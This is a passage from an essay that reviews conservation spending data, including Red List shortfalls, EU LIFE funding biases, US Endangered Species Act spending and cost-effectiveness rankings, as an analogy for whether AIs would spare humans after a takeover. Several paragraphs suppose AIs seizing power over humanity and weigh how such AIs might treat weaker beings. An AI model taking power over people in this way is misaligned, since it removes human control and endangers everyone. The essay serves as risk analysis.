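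Senior, Bagwyn and colleagues (2024), in *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity*, found that threatened species were much less likely to have enough protected habitat than to have controls on trade. They examined 5,963 threatened species that live on land, from groups in which experts have assessed whole families, including all amphibians, birds and mammals. For each of three major threats, they looked for the obvious remedy. Among species at risk from international trade, 76% had some form of trade control. Among those at risk from invasive species, 15% had a programme to control the invader. Among those at risk from habitat loss, only 9% had enough of their habitat in protected areas to meet a target set for each species. Three quarters of this last group lived in at least one protected area, so most had some protected habitat but less than their target.

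Governments may find it easier to write trade rules than to give up land. They have also promised to protect more land, and according to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*, national commitments would bring about 23% of the world's land and water under protection by 2030, against a shared target of 30%.

All this makes the loss of wild species weaker evidence against Christiano than it first appears. Saving every species would cost people about a thousandth of their income on the lowest estimate, plus a great deal of land. An AI as generous to humans as people are to wildlife would set aside hundreds of thousands of times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks would be enough to spare them. The $7.3 trillion is more worrying. Much of the harm people do to wildlife is a side effect of projects that have nothing to do with it, and setting money aside for conservation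 does little unless someone also changes those projects. An AI that set aside a millionth of its wealth for humans would still have to keep the rest of its industry from boiling the oceans.

### What the money buys

People who try to save a species often succeed, even when they start very late. Wiedenfeld and colleagues collected examples of this to argue against triage. In 1974 the Española giant tortoise of the Galápagos was down to 15 animals, and there are now well over 1,500. Biologists had presumed the Lord Howe Island stick insect extinct for 80 years when a population of 24 turned up in 2001. Keepers in Melbourne and elsewhere have since bred more than 14,500. The tree *Ramosmania rodriguesii* went from a single plant to hundreds.

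These examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they show that species can recover from tiny numbers, but not how often they do. Senior and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2020, 279 of the species in their database moved into a worse Red List category because their extinction risk had actually risen, while only 41 moved into a better one. Some conservation action was documented for 35 of the 41 species that improved and 187 of the 279 that got worse.

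Among the species whose category changed, 222 had documented help, and 35 of them (16%) improved. Of the 98 without documented help, 6 (6%) improved. The species with documented help were more likely to improve, but most of them still got worse. These figures don't come from an experiment, so the comparison may be biased. Conservationists may pick species that were more likely to recover anyway, which would make help look more effective than it is, or species in the most trouble, which would make it look less effective. A species that declined but would have died out without help also counts as a failure here. Mammals, amphibians and plants had fewer chances to change category than birds, which experts reassess about every four years.

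Some species go unprotected because no effective method exists, not because people are unwilling to help. In 74% of the cases where a species needed control of an invader and didn't have it, the invader was chytrid, a fungus that kills amphibians and has no effective treatment yet. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) divides the capacity to save a species into the motivation to act, the knowledge to design something that works, and the resources and institutions to carry it out. A superintelligence would presumably have plenty of the last two, so the most relevant evidence on whether it would spare humans comes from cases where people knew how to save a species and could afford to, but didn't bother.

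How common those cases are depends heavily on definitions. Senior and colleagues found that 58% of their species lacked both adequate habitat protection and any other documented measure, such as reintroduction or coverage by international law. The figure drops to 19% if living in any protected area counts as help. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, which covers 12,574 threatened animal species, including fish and corals, reports no documented action for about 41% of them. Of those 5,193 species, 1,324 are in the most endangered category.

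Senior and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether people have neglected a species or just failed to record their efforts to help it. They did test whether poverty is the main reason for neglect. If it were, threatened species found in only one country should be more likely to get help when that country has a larger economy. They found no link between a country's total output and the chance that such a species had no documented help. Total output is a crude measure of how much a country can afford, and record-keeping varies between countries, but the result offers little support for the hope that greater wealth alone brings more care.

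People also give up on species they think are doomed. Several of Wiedenfeld's co-authors say donors and officials have told them privately that they won't support work on the vaquita, a small porpoise, or the Sumatran rhinoceros, because they believe neither can recover. Wiedenfeld and colleagues think this is a mistake, because many species have recovered from similarly small populations. Rhinoceroses are popular, so popularity doesn't guarantee help once funders decide a species can't recover.

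### Which species get the money

Guenard and colleagues compared the funding for their 14,566 projects, which ran from 1992 to 2016, with the Red List. Only about 6% of threatened species had received any money, while 29% of the money went to species of "least concern", which are in no particular danger. Vertebrates received 82.9% of the $1.963 billion total, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. The press release gives a slightly lower total. Plants and insects each received about 6%, and fungi and algae received almost nothing.

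Spending within each group is just as uneven. Of the money for reptiles, 87% went to the seven species of marine turtle, although more than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened. Alice Hughes, one of the study's authors, said that a few large mammals may receive more than all of the nearly 12,000 reptile species combined. Funding also doesn't match how threatened each group is. *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation* reports that 41% of amphibians are threatened, compared with 25% of mammals and 14% of birds. Yet amphibians receive little funding, and Guenard and colleagues found that it was falling.

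Part of this bias is self-reinforcing. In *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (Lee, 2025), a summary from the researchers' own department, Hughes describes colleagues who switched to studying different animals purely because theirs were hard to fund. When fewer people study a group, its risk assessments go out of date, and it becomes harder to show that the group needs money. Freshwater snails have one of the highest rates of recent extinction and some of the oldest assessments.

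The European Union's LIFE programme, its main fund for environmental projects, allows a closer look at the same pattern. Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, went through 835 LIFE projects from 1992 to 2018 that aimed to conserve particular animals. Where a project named several species, they split its budget equally among them. Vertebrates received about €970 million and invertebrates about €150 million. Europe has around 1,800 known species of vertebrate and 130,300 of invertebrate, so the spending per species was

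$$\frac{970/1{,}800}{150/130{,}300}\approx 468$$

times higher for vertebrates.

Almost all of that gap exists because LIFE funded a much larger share of vertebrate species than of invertebrate species. It paid for work on 410 vertebrates, or 23% of those in Europe, and on 78 invertebrates, or 0.06%. The species that received money got similar amounts, averaging about €2.4 million for each vertebrate and €1.9 million for each invertebrate, though a few expensive projects for the freshwater pearl mussel raise the second average. Humanity would be in the position of a single species, so how an AI chose which weaker beings to help might matter more to humans than the size of its budget for helping them.

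Mammola and colleagues also tested whether a species' extinction risk, body size and online popularity predicted the number of LIFE projects for it. They measured popularity by how often people searched for the species on Google between 2010 and 2019. Their statistical model included all three factors and accounted for similarities between related species. Only popularity was a significant predictor. Most of the projects were for species that were not threatened.

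The model covers only species that already had at least one project, so it helps explain why the bear had more projects than some other funded animal but does little to explain why most beetles had none. Large animals also tend to be popular, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of popularity. A well-publicised project could itself lead people to search for the species on Google, so some of the popularity may be an effect of the funding. Some of the money for common animals may also have been well spent, since protecting the habitat of a widespread species can shelter rarer ones that live there, though Mammola and colleagues note that attempts to protect species this way have had mixed results.

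Both studies leave out a large part of conservation. *The bias in saving nature* (Butler Nature, 2025) points out that Guenard and colleagues counted documented projects by large funders, and so missed much local work and spending on whole habitats. Mammola and colleagues excluded projects aimed at ecosystems in general. Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes in 2023 was about a thousand times the yearly average in Guenard's sample. A national park protects its snails and mosses along with its deer, whether or not people like them. The 94% of threatened species that had no project of their own from the funders in the sample may therefore still have benefited from other conservation work.

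That distinction offers some hope to humans, who might survive an AI takeover because the AI wanted to keep something larger that includes them, such as all life on Earth. But this kind of protection often covers too little, as the 9% figure for habitat shows. It also depends on whether the boundary happens to include what a given species needs.

### What makes a species appealing

Researchers have measured appeal in two main ways, which Nguyen, Malina and colleagues (2023) review in *WASP* as background to a worldwide survey of how people see different species. The first is to count online searches, page views or mentions. This is cheap and covers thousands of species, but the counts reflect an animal's publicity as well as its attractiveness. The second is to ask people. In a choice experiment, for instance, researchers offer invented options that differ in features such as an animal's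 size or colour, and work out from the answers how much each feature matters. Related surveys ask how much people would pay to protect a species. These methods can separate looks from fame, though the payments are hypothetical and people may be more generous with imaginary money.

Many of these studies have found that size matters. Nguyen and colleagues describe an analysis that pooled nine studies of more than 13,000 vertebrates and found that body size was a good guide to popularity. But in a survey about Australian birds, people's choices favoured small, colourful species with pleasant songs. When asked to name the most attractive birds, the same people tended to name large ones that are prominent in Australian culture. The researchers attributed this to people knowing the large birds better, because Australians had promoted them more.

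Familiarity can override preferences based on appearance alone. The giant panda has been the emblem of the World Wildlife Fund since 1961, and it is now hard to tell how much of its appeal comes from the animal itself and how much from six decades of advertising. If something similar were true of AIs, humans would start with an advantage, because AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing about humans. This is speculation, and an AI could be very familiar with humans without wanting to keep them.

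Ladle and colleagues report that even among plants, species with attractive flowers receive more money whatever their risk of extinction. They also report that conservation of fungi favours large, visible species, many of which people eat. Fear and disgust make people less willing to pay to conserve an animal, and sometimes lead them to kill it.

The Java stingaree had none of the advantages that help a species attract money. It was a small, plain, disc-shaped ray that lived in shallow water off Indonesia. Scientists had known of it since the 1860s and knew roughly where it lived, and the Red List classed it as Critically Endangered from 2006. Yet according to *Too threatened to try*, a study of which rays and skates scientists choose to research, it attracted very little interest before it became the first marine fish known to have gone extinct because of human activity. Hardly anyone looked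 into what it needed, and nobody knows whether money would have saved it.

Demand for a species can also endanger it. Ladle and colleagues describe the anthropogenic Allee effect, in which collectors prize a species for its rarity, so its price rises as its numbers fall and hunting the last few becomes more profitable. The Chinese bahaba, a large fish used in traditional medicine, is now too scarce for anyone to make a living from, but fishers still catch it while they are after other fish because a single one is worth so much.

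## Spending under the US Endangered Species Act

US agencies must report each year what they spend on every species listed under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Since 1983 they have also had an official scale for deciding which species come first. Researchers can therefore compare a stated rule for helping other species with how people spent the money.

### How the Act works

Under the Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service handles most land and freshwater species. The National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine species, along with fish such as salmon that migrate between rivers and the sea. The agencies list a species as "endangered" or, if it is likely to become endangered later, as "threatened". (The Red List uses "threatened" for both levels of danger.) A subspecies or a separate population can also count as a species, which is why salmon appear on the Act's list many times.

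Anyone can nominate a species for listing, as Borck explains in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*. Since 1982 the agencies have had to decide on scientific grounds alone, but they can still delay. The Fish and Wildlife Service sometimes rules that a listing is "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species qualifies but others are more urgent.

Listing a species creates legal duties, which the Congressional Research Service summarises in *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* (2026). The two agencies must write recovery plans. Before any federal agency builds, funds or permits something that might affect a listed species, it must consult them and make sure that the project isn't likely to jeopardise the species' existence or damage its designated "critical habitat". The Act forbids people to harm an endangered animal, and officials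 have read this to include harm done by altering its habitat. The government can grant exemptions.

These duties don't depend on funding, so spending is only part of what Americans give up for listed species. Moore, Stokes and colleagues suggest in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World* that restrictions on land and business may well cost more than direct spending, though nobody has worked out the total. Protection is uneven here too. In 2020, only about 850 of more than 1,600 listed species had any designated critical habitat.

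### The official ranking

The Fish and Wildlife Service gives each listed species a priority number from 1, the most urgent, to 18. It combines three judgements. Let $t$ be the degree of threat (1 for high, 2 for medium, 3 for low) and $r$ the potential for recovery (1 for high, 2 for low). Let $u$ be distinctiveness: 1 if the species is the only one in its genus, the group of its closest relatives, 2 if it is an ordinary species, and 3 if it is a subspecies. The priority number is then

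$$6(t-1)+3(r-1)+u.$$

Threat always outweighs the other two factors. A subspecies under high threat with poor prospects scores $0+3+3=6$, while the only member of a genus, under medium threat and with good prospects, scores $6+0+1=7$ and ranks behind it. The formula does not include cost, so a species that needs $10,000 and one that needs $10 million can have the same score.

When two species tie, the Service favours the one whose protection conflicts with economic development. The Act itself gives conflict more weight. According to NOAA Fisheries, the marine fisheries service, the Act requires agencies to give priority to the species most likely to benefit from a recovery plan, particularly those in conflict with construction or other economic activity. Agencies must do so "without regard to taxonomic classification", so insects should have the same claim to priority as mammals.

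### Early evidence that size and appeal matter more

In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman examined how the US government decided which species to protect. They studied about 500 vertebrates, using spending records that began in 1989. They compared "scientific" traits, such as how endangered an animal is and whether it has close relatives, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and how far people regard it as a higher form of life. They found that visceral traits mattered much more to the government's decisions.

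They also found that agencies spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk. An earlier version of the study, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, names the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as animals that got a great deal of attention despite being in relatively little danger.

Borck repeated the analysis with records up to 1997 and got much the same result. In his model, for animals of equal length and rarity, a bird has a 72% chance of being listed, a mammal 59% and an amphibian 17%. Among listed vertebrates, spending nearly doubled with each step towards safety on a conservation group's five-point scale. The best-funded species, the sockeye salmon, received about $20 million a year in 1990 dollars. The worst-funded, a small fish called the Clear Creek gambusia, received $760, although it was rated critically imperiled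 on the same scale.

Officials probably spend more on safer species for reasons other than a preference for safety. Metrick and Weitzman suggested that people start protecting appealing animals earlier, so these are listed while a fair number remain, whereas an obscure fish is listed only when it is almost gone. Range size probably matters too. The five-point scale depends mostly on rarity, including the size of a species' range, so a widespread animal scores as safer, but it also costs more to protect because there is more ground to cover. Neither early study adjusted for range.

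### What a larger study found

Moore and colleagues did adjust for it. They used spending from 1993 to 2016 and added plants and invertebrates, which the earlier studies had left out. They first examined which of more than 64,000 North American species and subspecies had been listed, then modelled annual spending on those.

The model predicts the logarithm of spending, so exponentiating a coefficient gives a ratio of spending. The coefficient for plants, compared with amphibians, is −1.84, and $e^{-1.84}\approx 0.16$. A plant therefore gets about a sixth of what an amphibian gets if the two are alike in everything else the model includes.

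| Difference between two otherwise similar species | Ratio of annual spending |
|---|---|
| Plant instead of amphibian | 0.16 |
| Invertebrate instead of amphibian | 0.19 |
| Found in one more of the Service's administrative regions | 2.2 |
| In conflict with economic development | 1.3 |
| One step higher on the Service's three-step threat scale | 1.2 |
| High instead of low potential for recovery | 1.1 |
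| Range twice as large | 1.1 |

More threatened species now receive more money, as they should under the official formula, though the effect is modest. It also holds when Moore and colleagues follow the same species over time, which makes it less likely that some unmeasured trait explains it. Recovery potential has a smaller effect, and they detected no effect of distinctiveness. That order matches the formula, but the formula puts threat above everything else, and in practice being a vertebrate affects spending far more than threat does.

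Listing follows a similar pattern. The most endangered species are by far the most likely to be listed, but at the same level of danger, an invertebrate's odds of being listed are only about 9% of a mammal's. Moore and colleagues also had to leave many species out of their main forecasts because nobody had assessed them. About 60% of the species in their data have an unknown conservation status, and nearly all of those are plants, invertebrates or fungi.

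The study complicates the idea that charismatic species get more money. Moore and colleagues measured a species' fame by how often its name appears in English-language books. A typical change in fame altered spending on a species by about 0.5%, or some $200 for the median species. They also found no clear ranking in spending among mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, but the estimates are imprecise. Their best estimate is that a bird gets 2.4 times as much as a comparable amphibian, though the data fit anything from slightly less than an amphibian to more than six times as much.

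In the European Union's LIFE programme, by contrast, popularity was the only significant predictor of how many projects a species had. The results may differ because Google searches measure popularity better than books do, or because US agencies have legal duties to every listed species, popular or not. Charisma may still explain why people favour vertebrates. If an AI chose in the same way, the broad category it put humans in would matter much more to them than how likeable they were within that category.

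The most expensive species also include many unglamorous animals. Between 1993 and 2016, agencies spent $735 million on the pallid sturgeon, a bottom-feeding river fish, and $354 million on the bald eagle, the national symbol. The razorback sucker and the Rio Grande silvery minnow each received more than the grizzly bear.

### The species that get almost nothing

The Associated Press analysed the accounts for 2020, when agencies spent roughly $1.2 billion. Brown and Flesher (2024) report in *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species* that fish received 67% of the money, mammals 7%, birds about 5%, plants about 2% and insects 0.5%. Plants make up more than half of all listed species, but the more than 900 listed plants received about $26 million in total, or less than $29,000 each on average.

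The Virginia fringed mountain snail was at the bottom of the list, with $100, and more than 200 other species received nothing. The snail lives underground and has been seen only once in 35 years, so it isn't obvious how money could have helped it. Most of the neglected plants are easier to find. Congress almost left plants out of the Act, and botanists had to lobby to get them back in at the last moment. Faith Campbell, who studied that episode, told Brown and Flesher that plants lack the political clout of big animals that "attract favorable attention or get in people's way".

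A species with no reported spending may still have received help. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures Fiscal Year 2022* (2026) covers only spending that agencies can reasonably tie to a species. It leaves out many ordinary salaries, and the Service doesn't check the figures other agencies submit. Brown and Flesher list the California tiger salamander among the species with no spending in 2020, but two years later agencies reported $4.1 million for its Sonoma County population alone.

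Some defenders of the Act point out that fewer than 1% of listed species have died out, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of their protection may come from the ban on harming them rather than from spending. A few may also have disappeared unnoticed, because nobody spends money looking for them.

Leah Gerber, a conservation scientist at Arizona State University, wants to shift some of the money away from species that receive more than their recovery plans specify, including the spotted owl, the bull trout and the gopher tortoise. She told Brown and Flesher that a tiny fraction of the owl's budget could save whole species of cactus. Jamie Rappaport Clark, a former director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, called the debate a distraction from the real problem, which is that total spending is far too low. Both could be right, but a larger total wouldn't help the cacti much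 if agencies kept dividing it as they do now.

### Salmon, dams and conflict

About half of the money goes to Pacific salmon and steelhead, a kind of trout that migrates to the sea. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's accounts for 2022 show about $358 million spent on their 28 main listed populations, out of a total of $754 million, excluding land purchases. Moore and colleagues left these fish out of their spending model because they lacked data on the fish's range, so the ratios in the table describe how agencies divide the rest of the money.

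Spending on salmon is higher than their charisma would suggest because they live across a huge area and large hydroelectric dams block their rivers. Congress has given the agencies that run the dams a great deal of money for fish ladders, habitat restoration and monitoring. Native American tribes and commercial fishing businesses want the fish back, and both have political influence. People also eat salmon and fish for them for sport, so some of this spending is closer to maintaining a food supply than to kindness.

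Spending departs from the official ranking partly because other federal agencies do most of it. In 2022 they spent $522 million of the $754 million total, while the Fish and Wildlife Service spent $201 million. Saving species isn't these agencies' main purpose, and they have to deal with whichever species their projects affect, regardless of the priority numbers the Service has assigned.

Conflict with development attracts money more generally. The ratio in the table is 1.3. Borck, who studied only vertebrates and an earlier period, found a much larger effect, with species in conflict getting about four times as much as similar species that weren't. He found that moving down one place on the 18-point scale cost a species only about 5% of its funding. On those figures, a species at the very bottom of the scale but in conflict would receive

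$$e^{\,1.412-17\times 0.055}\approx 1.6$$

times as much as a species at the very top with no conflict. Borck treats this as a failure to follow the scale, where conflict is only a tiebreaker. Judged by the words of the Act, which single out species in conflict, it looks more like obedience. The preference for vertebrates has no such excuse.

Political influence also affected spending. In Borck's data, a vertebrate received about 2.3 times as much money if a senator from one of its home states sat on the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department.

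There are three reasons to be cautious about the conflict result. Species in conflict may be harder to save because people don't want to stop the activities that threaten them. The spending totals also include the cost of consultations over proposed projects, so some of the extra money goes to disputes about an animal rather than to helping it. Finally, Moore and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the same species before and after its conflict status changed, though such changes are uncommon.

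Spending under the Act is some evidence that weaker beings don't always lose as soon as they are in the way. Americans wrote a general rule against wiping out species, and because of it they spend most heavily on some of the animals that inconvenience them most. But courts, tribes, fishing businesses and members of Congress enforced the rule on behalf of the fish, and all of them had power over the people who ran the dams. Humans would have no such power over the AIs after an AI takeover, so they would need some of the AIs to take their side, or an AI that kept to a rule nobody could enforce.

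Total reported spending in 2022, including land, was $835 million. That is roughly 30 millionths of US output, well above the one millionth in Christiano's guess about human kindness. Without salmon and steelhead, the share would still be more than 15 millionths.

### What people say they would pay

If voters wanted to spend much more on listed species than the government does, the low budgets would be weaker evidence about human kindness and stronger evidence about politics. To examine this, Moore and colleagues collected 48 estimates, from 28 studies, of what households say they would pay to protect 36 listed species. The estimates came from choice experiments and from surveys that asked directly about a payment. They multiplied each estimate by the number of households in the area studied and compared the total with actual spending on the species.

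For most of the species, people said they would pay ten to a hundred times what agencies spend. When Moore and colleagues counted only households living near the animal, the stated amount still exceeded actual spending for about 90% of the species. Salmon were the main exception, because agencies spend so much on them.

These answers probably exaggerate what people would pay, partly because the money was imaginary and partly because each study covered only one or a few species. If a household offered $20 a year for one species and meant the same for all 1,700 or so listed species, it would owe $34,000 a year, which hardly anyone would pay. The studies also over-represent well-known animals. They include only one plant, three invertebrates and no amphibians, so they don't show that people would pay anything for the species that agencies neglect.

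A study of the Steller sea lion suggests that people may not want to help a species when they would bear the cost. Researchers told local residents that helping the sea lions would mean closing nearby fishing grounds. The residents' stated value for more sea lions was negative, meaning that on balance they would rather not have them. People elsewhere, who had no fishing income to lose, put a positive value on the sea lions.

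### Funding up to 2026

Congress has not kept the main budgets for the Act in line with inflation since 2017, according to Congressional Research Service figures in January 2026 dollars.

| Regular yearly funding | 2017 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, main conservation programme | $318 million | $278 million (2026) |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, grants to states | $71 million | $62 million (2026) |
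| Marine fisheries service, work under the Act | $197 million | $221 million (2025) |
| Pacific salmon recovery fund | $87 million | $65 million (2026) |

The 2026 figure for state grants includes $40 million from a separate conservation fund that began contributing in 2021. The total of all four lines fell by about 4% after inflation between 2017 and 2025, the last year with complete figures. The US economy grew during that time, so spending on this work fell by more as a share of national income. It did not stay at the fixed share that Greenblatt thinks natural. However, eight years is a short time, and regular budgets leave out one-off sums, such as the $125 million Congress added for recovery plans in 2022. A 2025 law cancelled whatever part of that money the Service had not yet committed.

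Staff numbers have fallen faster than budgets. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service lost 1,538 more employees than it hired. A witness from the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife told the Senate in March 2026 that the programme responsible for endangered species had lost a quarter of its staff, and that nearly 30% of planned recovery actions were on hold for lack of money. The Service has proposed cutting its workforce by another 10% for 2027.

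## Ranking species by cost-effectiveness in New Zealand and New South Wales

New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales have ranked species by formulas that include the chance of success and, unlike the official US ranking, the cost of saving each species. A planner who follows such a formula can save a species that they don't find appealing and that nobody lobbies for. These programmes therefore give some idea of how an AI that decided whom to help by calculation might treat weaker beings.

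### Noah's Ark as a budget problem

Much of the theory comes from Martin Weitzman, the economist who studied US spending on endangered species with Andrew Metrick. In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), Weitzman imagined that Noah's ark had too little room for every species. The size of the ark stands for the conservation budget, and a place on board stands for a project that improves a species' chance of survival.

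Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, restate the rule that Weitzman offered Noah. Each species gets a score,

$$R=(D+U)\times\frac{\Delta P}{C},$$

and Noah takes species aboard in order of score until the ark is full. $D$ is distinctiveness, or how much a species has that no other species has. $U$ is its direct utility, meaning whatever else people value it for. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019), a tribute on an economics blog, gives the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats as examples. $\Delta P$ is the increase in the species' chance of survival, and $C$ is what that increase costs.

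People easily confuse distinctiveness with appeal. In the earlier *What to preserve*, Weitzman observed that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. In the Noah's Ark rule, those qualities count toward $U$.

Weitzman pictured each species as a library whose books are its genes. Suppose two libraries each hold $E$ books found nowhere else, and both also hold the same $J$ books. If they survive independently, with chances $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected number of different books left after the flood is

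$$Ep_1+Ep_2+J\,[1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)].$$

Raising $p_1$ by 0.01 adds $0.01\,[E+J(1-p_2)]$ books. Suppose the first library has a 99% chance of surviving, the second has a 1% chance, $E$ and $J$ are both 100, and Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same price. Helping the first library adds 1.99 books, while helping the second adds only 1.01, because its shared books will almost certainly survive in the first library anyway. On these assumptions, Noah should help the species that is already more likely to survive.

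Weitzman also proved that the best plan is "extreme", meaning that Noah fully protects a favoured group, partially protects at most one more species, and gives all the others the bare minimum. But the proof assumes that each extra bit of safety for a species costs the same as the last. Courtois and colleagues note that for threatened Australian birds, each further reduction in extinction risk costs more as the risk approaches zero. Where that is true, Noah may do better to give his favourites less than full protection and spend some of the money on the rest.

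They add that the rule suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a wild habitat, because it ignores how species affect one another. If a predator and its prey are equally valuable, Noah should protect the prey, since that helps both. A species that takes resources from others should score lower than it would if judged alone.

### The project prioritization protocol

Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Hugh Possingham designed a similar rule for New Zealand's Department of Conservation and published it in 2009. They called it the project prioritization protocol (PPP). Bennett, Maloney and Possingham (2015), in *Biodiversity gains from efficient use of private sponsorship for flagship species conservation*, describe how it works for the country's 700 most threatened species. More than 100 experts listed the actions that would give each species about a 95% chance of lasting 50 years, and each project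 then gets a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{V\times B\times S}{C}.$$

$V$ is the value the planner places on the species. $B$, the benefit, is how much the project would raise the chance that the species is secure in 50 years. $S$ is the chance that the project succeeds, and $C$ is its total cost. $B \times S$ is roughly Weitzman's $\Delta P$, and $V$ replaces his $D+U$. New Zealand based $V$ on a species' place in the family tree, its threat status and whether it lives only in New Zealand, and gave no weight to its charm.

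If two species need the same predator control at the same site, the planner charges half the cost to each species' project. A species therefore scores better if it lives alongside others that the planner also wants to save. The planner removes the least cost-effective project, then the next, until the remaining projects fit the budget.

Suppose a planner has $3 million and four invented projects, and gives every species a value of 1.

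| Project | Benefit | Chance of success | Cost | Species saved in expectation | Score per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail | 0.5 | 0.9 | $0.5 million | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Frog | 0.6 | 0.8 | $1 million | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Parrot | 0.4 | 0.7 | $1.5 million | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Large mammal | 0.5 | 0.5 | $3 million | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The snail, the frog and the parrot use up exactly $3 million, and together they save $0.45+0.48+0.28=1.21$ species in expectation. The mammal gets nothing.

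Now suppose the planner decides that the mammal is worth 12 times as much as each of the others. Its score becomes $12\times0.25/3=1.0$, which beats the snail's 0.90, so it takes the whole budget. The expected number of species saved falls to 0.25, although only the mammal's assigned value has changed. The mammal reaches the top of the list once its value passes 10.8. A planner who compared whole packages instead of working down a list would switch to the mammal at a lower value, 4.84, where $0.25V$ overtakes 1.21.

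The planner has to supply that value from outside the method. More research on snails and mammals would improve the other three numbers, but it couldn't establish that one mammal is worth 12 snails. Metrick and Weitzman made this point in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998) when they called "the fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in the field, meaning that people haven't settled what they are trying to maximise.

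Joseph and her colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with real New Zealand projects. They could fund 16 of 32 projects when they counted all species equally, but only 11 when they weighted species by value. The smaller number isn't necessarily a mistake, because those 11 were worth more by the chosen weights. Ranking by threat status alone or by species value alone, both common approaches, covered fewer species than a ranking that used cost and the chance of success.

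### A price list for 368 species

New South Wales adopted the protocol for its Saving our Species programme, launched in December 2013, but left out the value term. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes the results. Most of the team worked for the state government, and Maloney and Possingham were co-authors, so the paper is largely an account by the people who designed and ran the system.

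Planners first excluded species that the method didn't suit, such as those scientists knew too little about and those that range too widely to protect at particular sites. That left 368 species: 312 plants, 47 animals and 9 fungi. Experts spent one to three hours in workshops on each species, working out the fewest sites and actions that would give it a 95% chance of having a viable population in 100 years.

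They based their initial estimate of the benefit on the species' Red List category. They assumed that without targeted help a Vulnerable species has a 90% chance of being viable in 100 years, an Endangered one 30% and a Critically Endangered one 5%. Raising each of these to 95% gives benefits of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.90. Experts could revise the figures, but a Critically Endangered species typically started with 18 times the benefit of a Vulnerable one. Being close to extinction therefore raised a species' score, while a high cost or a low chance that the work would succeed lowered it.

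The experts estimated those odds by judging, for each action, the probability that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would respond. They then multiplied all the estimates together, which lowers the odds for projects with many actions. A plan with ten actions, each 90% likely to work, has a 35% chance of success ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$).

Scores fell steeply as project costs rose, with costs over 50 years ranging from about A$17,000 to A$23.5 million. Brazill-Boast and colleagues found no significant relationship between a project's score and either its benefit or its chance of success. Plants did well, unlike under the US Endangered Species Act. Only three animals made the top band of 80 projects, compared with the nine expected by chance.

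The ranking also shows what it would cost to save more species, starting with the best-ranked.

| Species covered | Total cost a year | Average for each species added |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | $483,000 | $4,800 |
| First 200 | $1.82 million | $13,400 |
| First 300 | $4.94 million | $31,200 |
| All 368 | $9.82 million | $71,800 |

The last 68 species cost almost as much as the first 300. A government that only wanted an impressive number of species could have stopped at 200 and paid less than a fifth of the full price. New South Wales instead planned complete projects for more than 300 of the species it manages at particular sites, and committed $100 million to the wider programme for 2016 to 2021. Under its previous programme, it had carried out every priority action for only 49 species between 2007 and 2011. Brazill-Boast and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate the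 effect of the ranking from that of the extra money.

When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect the experts' uncertainty, an average project's likely rank spanned about 60 places, so the programme sorts projects into five broad bands. Managers don't automatically stop funding a project when its rank falls, because conservation work needs time to show results. They also consider things the score leaves out, such as local people's expertise and a species' role in its ecosystem.

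### What sponsors of famous birds pay for

New Zealand's formula did not count a species' charm, but private sponsors did. Bennett and colleagues studied ten threatened birds that businesses sponsored: seven kinds of kiwi, the kākāpō (a flightless parrot), the whio (a duck) and the takahē (a large flightless bird). The sponsors gave about NZ$1.3 million a year, while full recovery work for the ten would have cost about NZ$7 million.

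The researchers then asked how many more of the 700 species New Zealand could protect with that $1.3 million, depending on how it was spent. They ran the ranking with government budgets from $5 million to $50 million a year and averaged the results.

| How the $1.3 million is used | Extra species protected, on average |
|---|---|
| On the sponsored birds, ignoring other species | 1.4 |
| On the sponsored birds, choosing work that also helps the most other species | 2.8 |
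| On any of 22 popular species, choosing work in the same way | 3.3 |
| On the most cost-effective projects for any species | 7.1 |

Sponsorship occasionally reduced the number of species protected. With a government budget of $40 million, the kākāpō didn't qualify for funding without a sponsor. A sponsor's contribution lowered its cost just enough for it to make the list, given its very high distinctiveness and the largest possible benefit. But the government still had to pay about $1.9 million a year for it, some 19 times the average for the other funded species. That pushed cheaper species off the list, and the country protected fewer species than if nobody had donated.

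Bennett and colleagues still defend flagship species. Such cases were uncommon in their model. The figure of 7.1 also assumes that donors would give just as much if they couldn't choose the bird, and many people and businesses may prefer to give to a flagship. If the alternative is no donation, 1.4 extra species is a gain. The researchers suggest steering sponsors towards work that popular and obscure species both need, which doubled the gain in their model. They also suggest telling sponsors about the other species they are helping.

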